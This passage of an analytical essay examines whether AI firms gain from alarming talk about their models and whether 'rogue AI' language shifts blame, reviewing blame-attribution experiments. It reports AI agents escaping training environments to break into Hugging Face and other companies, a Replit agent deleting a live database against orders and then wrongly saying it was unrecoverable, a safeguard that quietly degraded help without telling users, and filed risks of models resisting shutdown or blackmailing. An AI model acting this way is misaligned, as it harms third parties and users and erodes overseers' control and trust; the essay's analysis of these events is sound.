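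Goedecke replies that comparing models to humans doesn't make the company less responsible. If overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that interns lack minds before blaming OpenAI. The logic is correct, but people would probably blame the interns a little too, and the critics fear that they will blame the models in the same way.

People inside the AI industry disagree about whether to describe models in human terms, which suggests that such language isn't simply the industry's line. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google DeepMind wants researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing". Her colleague Henry Shevlin warns of "insufficient anthropomorphism", because people who think of models as mere tools will expect them to be more passive than they are. Sam Altman insists the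 technology is a tool, while an OpenAI researcher known as Roon prefers to picture "guys living in computers".

The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar offers an explanation that would hold whichever side of this disagreement is right. She told The Indian Express that companies switch between the two descriptions as it suits them, calling the system autonomous and surprising after a spectacular public harm and a tool that a customer misused after a mundane one. A single statement from Altman can't test this, because it fits her account whichever word he chooses. Testing it would require comparing what companies say after many incidents of both kinds.

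### What is verbal and what a test could settle

Some of this dispute is about wording. If one writer says the agents "wanted" to fool the scorer and another says they "tended to attack it when stuck", but both expect the same behaviour next time, they don't disagree about the machine. Whether a model has experiences is a real question, but the security of a test environment doesn't depend on the answer.

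Calling a model misaligned depends on whether its tendency to go out of bounds persists when the setting changes and after the company has tried to fix it. A tester could give the same model different tasks, instructions and levels of supervision, and count how often it goes out of bounds. After the company retrained the model, the tester would count again in settings the retraining had not covered. If the rate fell almost to nothing everywhere, OpenAI would have repaired a defect, much as a manufacturer might repair Gravestein's toaster. If it fell only in the settings used for retraining, the tendency would have persisted, and anyone relying on the new test scores would underestimate how often the model goes out of bounds elsewhere.

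OpenAI's experiments with its public set-up suggest that the setting matters a great deal. But similar behaviour appeared in several models and on tasks unrelated to hacking, which suggests that the setting is not the only cause.

Persistence of this kind would still not mean that a model has aims of its own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have revised some of their assumptions since 2025, according to The Indian Express's account of their newer essay. They concede that companies controlled their agents less well than the two writers had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they see little evidence so far of goals that persist, since the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks and people could intervene. According to the newspaper, a stronger claim would require agents that pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them,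 or repeatedly break through controls meant to hold them.

The agents got back onto the internet after OpenAI's partial repair in July, which is weak evidence of the last of these. The tendency persisted after a change to the network, but the repair did not change the model, and the controls the agents got through were not serious.

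## Whether talk of dangerous AI makes companies money

Petra Molnar suspects that companies call AI autonomous or a mere tool depending on which description benefits them. Cade Diehm of the World Ethical Data Foundation thinks the benefit is money, writing in Raconteur that "with every new scare another zero is added to someone's valuation". He gives no figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI closed part of a large funding round and Anthropic sold shares to the public, both after months of alarming news about their models.

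### How danger could pay

A warning about a model can also advertise its abilities. Investors and buyers can't easily judge a model they haven't used, but a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is telling them that it hacks very well. Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good," as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

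Only some dangers make a product look better in this way. A bank might pay a great deal for a model that breaks into the bank's own systems on request and reports the vulnerabilities, but it has no use for one that breaks into someone else's. The Hugging Face break-in showed both the skill and the disobedience, so a customer could reasonably think more highly of OpenAI's research afterwards and less highly of its products.

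Withholding a model is also a weak signal of its quality by itself, because a company gives up far fewer sales by holding back a mediocre model than an excellent one. The signal becomes more convincing when outsiders can try the model.

A company can also talk about danger to present itself as responsible and therefore worthy of trust. Anthropic describes its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. On the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But this image depends on a clean record. Anthropic could look more careful than OpenAI after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, but nine days later it disclosed three break-ins of its own. Boston 25 News also quotes Anthropic's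 warning to investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could cause a backlash and regulation that would hurt its business. If Anthropic reliably gained from its rivals' accidents, it would have less reason to list them as a risk.

Fear of AI can also lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Consider a hypothetical law that made every developer spend $50 million on testing. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), so it would spend about 0.15% of that revenue on the tests. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Amodei has called for the government to test every model above a certain level of capability before release. Such a threshold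 would exempt start-ups with weak models. It would burden developers with strong models and little revenue the most, including some that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Rules prompted by fear of dangerous AI can hurt the large AI companies too. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' help with cybersecurity as a condition of releasing them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the closed American model it turned to refused to help, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

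### The publicity-stunt theory

Gebru called OpenAI's announcement of the break-in branding and marketing. Some people go further and say the break-in itself was a stunt. Mowshowitz complained in the summer that many still believed this. When Casey Newton posted about the notes an OpenAI agent had reportedly left on escaping its constraints, a Bluesky user told him the story was "basically a marketing pitch".

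Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, reprints two replies to the claim that the breach of Hugging Face was a publicity stunt. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote that some people become "staggeringly credulous" if a story sounds cynical enough, and that no company would advertise a product by saying that it goes out of control and commits felonies. John David Pressman pointed out that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face disclosed that report publicly five days before OpenAI named its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the breach was a stunt, either Hugging Face took part and made a false police report, or OpenAI deliberately broke into another company for publicity and gave it grounds for a criminal complaint.

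Miles and Pressman assume that the break-in was a felony, which is less certain than they suggest. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo doubts that OpenAI could be the defendant in a criminal case, because nobody there intended the agents to go near Hugging Face. But this doubt weakens the stunt theory, because an accident may not be a crime if nobody intended it, whereas a stunt would have been intentional.

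To stage the hack for publicity, OpenAI would also have had to recruit or deceive several other organisations. Modal Labs, another technology company, told reporters that OpenAI's agent had got into its systems as well, as Fortune (2026) confirmed. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, in addition to the review by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI also didn't notice the attack for days, whereas a company that had staged it would presumably have been watching.

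That failure to notice also makes people suspicious, because it seems hard to believe. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Willison (2026) passes on the developer Martin Alderson's explanation that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once, with almost unlimited budgets and perhaps on several versions of the model. One batch could then misbehave without attracting attention. Alderson was guessing in July, but OpenAI turned out to have launched tens of thousands of agents.

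Newton calls the stunt theory ridiculous. He gives more weight to the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its model's abilities, though he doubts any benefit outweighs the risk of a model that can't be controlled. But OpenAI could have gained from a flattering description of the break-in and still wished it had never happened.

By making the attack sound impressive, OpenAI also made it harder to explain why its own safety framework did not require it to halt development. Newton points out that the framework sets a "critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework says OpenAI will halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not respond when Newton asked whether the rule applied.

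### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Critics have also accused AI companies of using warnings as marketing when no model had escaped. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear.

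OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. GPT-2 could produce convincing text, as OpenAI had said, but holding back the last version gave the public very little protection. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over those nine months doesn't prove that the original worry was insincere, since we would also expect to see little misuse if the delay had worked.

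It is hard to say what OpenAI earned from the episode. OpenAI was a nonprofit in February 2019 and not selling GPT-2. It set up a profit-making arm the next month, and Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion. The publicity and the model itself may both have helped attract that investment.

Anthropic made a similar announcement on 7 April 2026, saying that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in major operating systems and web browsers to release to the general public. It instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Trent wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos* that such announcements "hit like catnip" for technology journalists. The computer scientist Yann LeCun called the reaction "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX, and argued that smaller and cheaper models could probably do much the same. Gary Marcus thought the model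 was overhyped, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw a pattern of strong claims from AI companies.

Cisco and CrowdStrike, which had worked with the model, were more impressed than the critics and suggested that tools like Mythos could greatly reduce the time needed to find vulnerabilities. They had better information than most of the critics, but they also sell protection against hackers, which gave them a commercial reason to take the threat seriously. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the model as broadly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old.

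Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). This version, Fable 5, came with safeguards, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The quick release is therefore weak evidence for a critic who argues that the danger was never serious, because it shows little about what the unguarded model could have done in the wrong hands.

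In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that got past security scans, according to Mowshowitz, so the fear that a model of this class could attack real companies was well founded. Claude Opus 4.7, a less powerful model, also broke into a real company. That fits LeCun's view that the ability was not unique to Mythos, although we can't tell from two incidents how much better Mythos was. The charge of hype is therefore stronger against the claim that Mythos was unique than against the claim that it was dangerous.

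Anthropic's caution also annoyed its customers. At first, a safeguard made Fable 5 give users worse help with building advanced AI without notifying them when it did so. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and the technology blogger Robert Scoble said he had never seen the AI community so angry at a major release, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard so that users would know when it applied.

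### Costs and gains after the break-in

OpenAI's setbacks after July 2026 are easier to list than its gains. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

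The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model may have been very capable, but OpenAI could not earn anything from it while this danger remained.

OpenAI also had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company faced an inquiry from Senator Josh Hawley (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and further questions from Congress (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as the agency confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic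 and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. The subpoenas cover some of the companies' marketing materials as well as their safety records (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*), so a company that boasts about a dangerous model may have to explain the boast to a regulator.

Nobody has totaled these costs. An 11-day pause delays future products by an unknown amount, and an investigation can end in a large penalty or none.

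On the other side, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. The company then sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation and in early November closed on about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives the valuation first sought as $1.5 trillion.) By 12 November the total raised had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

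OpenAI was worth 47% more than in March and 11% less than it had hoped. People could cite these figures to argue either that scares raise valuations or that they lower them. NDTV attributes the cooler mood to spending on infrastructure and possible obstacles to building data centres, and doesn't mention the break-in. If Klingebiel is right that executives' warnings helped to cause the protests against data centres, talk of danger may have lowered OpenAI's valuation by adding to those obstacles.

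Anthropic's listing is the better case for the critics. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had announced, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering on record. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had spoken of "very real risks" before ringing the opening bell. However, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options, less than the $2 trillion people had discussed in early October, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

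Anthropic's revenue is another way to test whether talk of dangerous AI makes companies money. The Tech Portal reports the company's third-quarter and nine-month revenue and its growth since the second quarter, which is enough to calculate revenue for each of the first two quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | News about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $4.7 billion | not given | |
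| April–June | about $11.5 billion | about 140% | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, then released a safeguarded model of its class |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Hugging Face break-in; Anthropic disclosed three break-ins; Amodei called for a slower pace |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, just after the company had called its best model too dangerous to release, which seems to support the theory that talk of dangerous AI makes companies money. But growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when the news was much more alarming. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers disliking some of Anthropic's recent models and to OpenAI's newest model being impressive.

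### Why a rising valuation proves little

A company's valuation is its revenue multiplied by the price investors will pay for each dollar of that revenue. Suppose a company doubles its revenue in a year when a frightening incident makes investors pay 20% less per dollar. Its valuation changes by a factor of

2 × 0.8 = 1.6

If a company's valuation rises by 60% after an incident but would have doubled without it, the incident reduced the company's gain. Anyone who looked only at the overall rise would conclude that the incident had raised the valuation.

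Actual revenue has grown much faster than in the example. Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to September was about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. Both companies also released stronger models in those months, which would raise a valuation whether or not anyone found the models frightening. Investors' opinion of the whole sector also rose and fell. Anthropic's value swung by hundreds of billions of dollars within its first day of trading, without any new information about the danger of its models.

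An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could show two groups of corporate buyers the same description of a model, with a safety warning added for one group, and ask both how capable they think the model is and what they would pay for it. They would need to test warnings about misuse by criminals separately from warnings about a model that ignores instructions, since the second kind could easily put buyers off. For investors, economists could run an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so its next disclosure could provide the data. Diehm and Newton reach opposite conclusions about who gains, but neither cites evidence of this kind.

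Until somebody runs such tests, a share prospectus is a useful substitute, because it shows what a company says about danger when asking for money. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that this section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks include models resisting shutdown or using blackmail to stay in operation.

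American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common, so the warnings may not be aimed at attracting investors. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that Anthropic was playing the danger down. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment problems as mostly routine, and he thought Anthropic wanted "to sound as much as possible like a normal company". Even a filing that is mild for Anthropic can be extreme by Wall Street's standards. But if talk of catastrophe helped to sell shares, it would be odd for Anthropic to tone it down in its offering document.

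### Companies that reject the warnings

Much of the AI industry does not talk this way. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, dozens of companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among them, and that OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open tools for defending computer systems, which Newton regards mainly as a lobbying effort.

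Nvidia also used the break-in to argue that defenders need advanced AI they can inspect and run themselves. It talked about dangerous attackers but resisted the conclusion that powerful models need tighter control. That position suits a company that sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

Some prominent investors agree with Nvidia. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2023 that fear of AI was a moral panic and that some chief executives stood to profit from the regulation it would bring. His firm is still among the investors in OpenAI's November round, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Nvidia and Microsoft, which had opposed restrictions on open models, joined a $26 billion private purchase of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Investors can evidently back a company while disagreeing with what it says about danger,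 so these investments aren't evidence that the warnings worked.

These divisions make it misleading to say that "the industry" benefits from fear. A ban on Chinese open-weight models, which the Trump administration was reportedly considering in July, would remove competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic but deprive Hugging Face of the model it used to analyse the attack. Compulsory tests might help Anthropic and slow Meta. Companies that never mention catastrophe might still profit when other people's warnings make AI seem powerful, but Nvidia and Meta have spent money and effort opposing the rules those warnings encourage, so they seem to expect a loss. OpenAI's interests are less clear, because it signed the letter defending open models after reportedly lobbying in Washington for restrictions on the Chinese ones.

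## Whether agent language moves blame from the firm to the machine

Even if alarming talk about a model sells nothing, it could help the company by making people blame the company less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) begins with a case from Stanford Medical Center. In 2020, only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians were in the priority group for COVID-19 vaccines, although some administrators and remote workers were. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting residents chanted "Algorithm sucks", so the excuse had directed some of their anger at the algorithm but hadn't stopped the protest.

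Describing a machine as an agent could lead people to blame the machine more, blame the firm less, or assign less blame in total. Suppose people score blame from 0 to 10, and after reading a plain account of an accident they give the firm 8 and the machine 2. If the word "rogue" raises the machine's score to 5 but leaves the firm's at 8, the firm has gained nothing. If blame shifted from the firm to the machine, each might score 5. If the firm's score fell to 5 and the machine's stayed at 2, total blame would fall, but none would move to the machine. The critics' charge requires the firm's score to fall, so an experiment that measures only the machine's score can't confirm it.

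Some older experiments show how people judged a robot but not how they judged its maker. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* summarises work in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task. People also gave a robot more blame or credit if it behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not contributed directly to the task.

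### Sharing out 100% of the blame

Joo tested whether people blame an AI more, and the humans around it less, when they think it has a mind. Joo ran all three studies in early 2022, before ChatGPT. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got about 8% and the company 35%. Participants also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. With each extra point, they assigned the AI about four percentage points more responsibility and the company about three fewer. This is only a correlation, and people already inclined to blame machines may have been quicker to credit them with minds.

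The other two studies were experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that allocated vaccines unfairly or censored important news. Joo presented the AI to some of them as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party's fault from 1 to 7 and could give every party a high rating. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was a fun-loving guitarist named Tony who could "make intentional decisions". Participants in this experiment again had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties.

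| Party | Fault from 1 to 7, plain AI | Fault from 1 to 7, Tay | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, Tony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Company's AI team | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

In both experiments, the humanlike AI attracted more blame than the plain one, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but still less than any of the humans. The company's blame score fell only when participants' ratings had to add up to 100. When participants could rate freely, they blamed every party slightly more, including the company, but only the AI's increase was statistically significant. The humanlike AI shared the name Tay with Microsoft's racist chatbot, which might have turned some participants against it, but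 they liked and trusted it about as much as the nameless version.

Because the shares of blame add up to a fixed total, the AI can gain four points only if the others lose a combined four. The company lost the most, but the programmer's share rose by nearly half that amount. If the programmer and the AI team count as part of the firm, the firm's combined share fell only from 83% to 79%.

The evidence that the company itself loses blame is also weak. The effect was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34), and Joo had not predicted which party would benefit. The result reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = .045) only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .09. Joo advises caution because the result depended on how participants expressed blame.

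### An algorithm named Charles

Companies also care whether customers forgive them. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) compared how people react to a brand when an algorithm makes a mistake and when employees make the same one. In one experiment, 157 Americans read about an electronics company whose advertisement for a charity campaign had referred to a "Chinese virus". They could donate some of their $1.50 payment to the charity through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

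Here the blame seems to have disappeared. In another experiment, 251 people read about a safety defect in Fiat Chrysler cars. They held an algorithm less responsible for the defect than employees (4.5 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), and thought slightly better of the brand when the algorithm was at fault. A company can therefore benefit from blaming a machine, at least if people think of it as a machine.

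Srinivasan and Abi then told 372 people that an investment company had lost its customers' money because of an error by a financial manager, an algorithm, or an algorithm named Charles. Participants' average opinion of the brand was 4.25 after the unnamed algorithm's error, 3.74 after Charles's and 3.63 after the manager's. When participants said how much of a possible $5 bonus they would donate through the company, the averages were $2.05, $1.60 and $1.57, in the same order. Naming the algorithm lowered both measures by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, which removed most of the unnamed algorithm's advantage over the manager.

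Srinivasan and Abi think people see a humanlike algorithm as more capable of acting, hold it more responsible for the harm, and so respond more negatively to the brand. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns that companies with humanlike algorithms are "likely to have more negative responses from consumers when something goes wrong". The criti-hype charge would instead lead us to expect a humanlike machine to draw blame away from the firm.

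One name is weak evidence for that conclusion. Srinivasan and Abi did not measure whether participants credited Charles with a mind. No participants read about Charles working well, so some may just have disliked a company that gives its software a first name. Opinion of a brand also differs from blame, since a person can think a company is reckless and still like its products.

Other experiments in the series point the same way as the one about Charles. In one, 310 people read about Twitter's algorithm, which gave the brand no protection if it was described as learning from data. In another, 328 students read about a fashion retailer's algorithm, which gave the brand no protection if it was described as working interactively with customers. Participants also thought worse of a university when its algorithm misjudged applicants' personalities than when its staff did. A chatbot learns from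 data, converses with its users and does many tasks that call for judgement. If these results still hold, its maker would get little of the protection that an ordinary algorithm provides.

After an algorithm's error, people thought worse of Fiat Chrysler if it promised more supervision by managers rather than by technology (4.13 against 4.71, among 368 participants). Srinivasan told Brooks that a company using human supervisors might be wiser not to publicise it. OpenAI's critics want more people watching its agents, but announcing such supervision may not improve customers' opinion of the company.

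### Blaming the nearest person

Agent language can also move responsibility from one human to another. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) takes its example from a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a young artist whose code Obvious had apparently reused.

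Epstein and colleagues wrote two accounts of an artwork like this one. In one, an artist used AI as a tool, and in the other, the AI was an artist that acted independently. Some participants read that the work had sold at a prestigious auction house, and others read that it had violated copyright law and led to a fine. The test statistics imply that about 320 people took part.

Participants who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI (about 0.3 standard deviations) and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm (about 0.35), and less to the human artist (about 0.4). When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, they again shifted some of the total from the artist to the technologist. Epstein and colleagues found no sign that these effects differed between credit and punishment.

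When the AI was called an agent, people assigned less responsibility to its user and more to its maker, and calling it a tool did the reverse. An AI company usually resembles the technologist more than the artist, so this result is also evidence against the charge. But the Hugging Face break-in had no separate user, so the experiment doesn't show whether agent language would increase or reduce OpenAI's blame. Epstein and colleagues also changed both the AI's actions and the words used to describe it, and they say that either could explain the result.

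The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failing automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the people responsible for it. Epstein and colleagues give the example of an airline passenger who shouts at the employee beside a kiosk after a cancellation the employee had no part in. The on-call staff who advised OpenAI in June 2026 that the test run did not need to stop could be blamed in the same way, though they had more to do with the failure than the airline employee had with the cancellation.

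Here a human takes the blame for a machine, the reverse of what the critics fear. A company can benefit either way. "It's only a tool" may be a better excuse than "it went rogue" if the company can point to an outside user. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people, repeated in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed a person more for producing harmful content with a language model than without one. The experiment measured blame only for users, so it doesn't show whether people blamed the model's maker less.

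### When the AI chooses to break the law

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports more recent experiments in which participants read about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty people read that a user had told the AI only to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen hacking on its own. On separate scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. In a second study, with about 160 people, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47 when the user had ordered the hacking.

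Carro and Lagnado changed the events in the story as well as the words, so these numbers don't prove that talk of autonomy shifts blame. Somebody who orders a bank robbery deserves more blame than somebody who asks for money and gets a robbery, so the participants were judging sensibly. Likewise, if OpenAI's agents picked their target without being told to, it is accurate to report that. People might blame OpenAI less after learning it, but they would be responding to the facts rather than to hype.

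Participants blamed an AI less than a person for the same decision. In a third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the bank. That person received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. A user who had innocently told an AI to make money was rated 50, about twice as high as an AI that had innocently told a person to do so. People seem to look for a human to blame, even if that human asked for nothing illegal.

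The fourth study, with 159 people, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the AI again chose by itself to hack, and the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants still considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI, and about as able to foresee them. Compared with people who had read the story without a developer, they judged the user much less harshly and the AI about the same.

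In the other version, the user ordered the hacking and the developer had run the tests but ignored the results. The developer's scores for causality and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions, although the AI was much more autonomous in one of them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an AI's autonomy protects its developer from blame, and it found no such effect. But the developer's misconduct also differed between the versions. If participants thought skipping the tests was worse than ignoring their results, this could have offset some protection from the AI's autonomy.

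The fifth study should worry critics who hope that more technical language will keep blame on people. Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user, who had again asked only for money, a blame score of 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. They may have spread responsibility over more parts and left less for the user. The story had no developer, so we don't know whether a company would also have been blamed less.

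### Grok's apology and Replit's panic

Newspaper descriptions are rarely as careful as the ones in these experiments. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the chatbot as a speaker with intentions. They add that this grammar may strengthen people's tendency to humanise a machine without causing it.

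Some headlines go further and report a machine's remorse. In early January 2026, several outlets reported that Grok had apologised for generating a sexualised image of young girls. A user had prompted Grok to write the apology, and when another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote that too. The apology was therefore not evidence of regret, and it did not commit xAI to compensating anybody or changing anything. xAI answered journalists' questions with an automatic message accusing the established media of lying.

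After the "MechaHitler" episode in July 2025, xAI apologised through Grok's account, writing as "we". The headline "Grok apologises" would have obscured the fact that the apology came from the company. When Grok "apologised" six months later, in January, the company had made no statement, and the headline obscured that. A reporter can avoid both mistakes by finding out who wrote the words and who asked for them.

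Also in July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. When he demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and headlines repeated the word. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Given that error, the agent's account of its own state of mind was weak evidence, and at best a reason to check the logs.

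Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Readers could learn much more about the cause from this announcement than from the word "panicked", because it meant the product had let an experimental change reach real data. The agent had still ignored an instruction, so this was another case in which a firm's poor safeguards and a model's bad behaviour both contributed.

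The headlines about Hugging Face were less extreme. Straight Arrow quotes CNBC's "OpenAI cyber models broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face" as an example of coverage that followed the company's framing. Another example, from ABC7, relayed OpenAI's claim that its technology had "acted on its own". Both present the machine as the actor, but they also name OpenAI, so readers still have somebody to blame. Two headlines chosen to illustrate a complaint can't show how most of the press covered the break-in. That would require a systematic sample and a count of how often the machine is the subject of the sentence and how often the company's name is missing.

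The Irish Times columnist who wants humans held responsible admits that he uses "rogue AI" as a convenient shorthand. His best evidence against OpenAI is its delay in reporting the intrusion in the Australian case. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a generic address. The agent played no part in that delay, so a headline about it would have to make the company its subject.

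### Opinions and penalties

None of these experiments presented the same break-in under two headings, "AI goes rogue" and "OpenAI loses control of its AI", and let people rate OpenAI freely. Joo's experiment with Tay comes closest, and the company's rating did not fall. But its tall man with a dog is very different from a swarm of hacking agents, and people may react differently to a frightening machine than to a likeable one.

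The experiments also gave participants the relevant facts. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the developer had skipped its tests. When OpenAI first announced the Hugging Face break-in, the public did not know about the alerts that its staff had received in June. If talk of rogue agents makes reporters and officials less likely to look for such facts, it could protect a company without changing how people judge the facts once they know them. Experiments that give participants all the facts can't detect that effect.

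A rating of blame also does not translate into a penalty. Joo cautions, as do Carro and Lagnado, that people's answers to a story may not match what they would do in a real case, and courts have their own rules for assigning responsibility. Srinivasan and Abi came closest to a real penalty by letting people withhold money, but the amounts were small and the charity would have borne the loss.

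## Whether companies can plead that the AI did it

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

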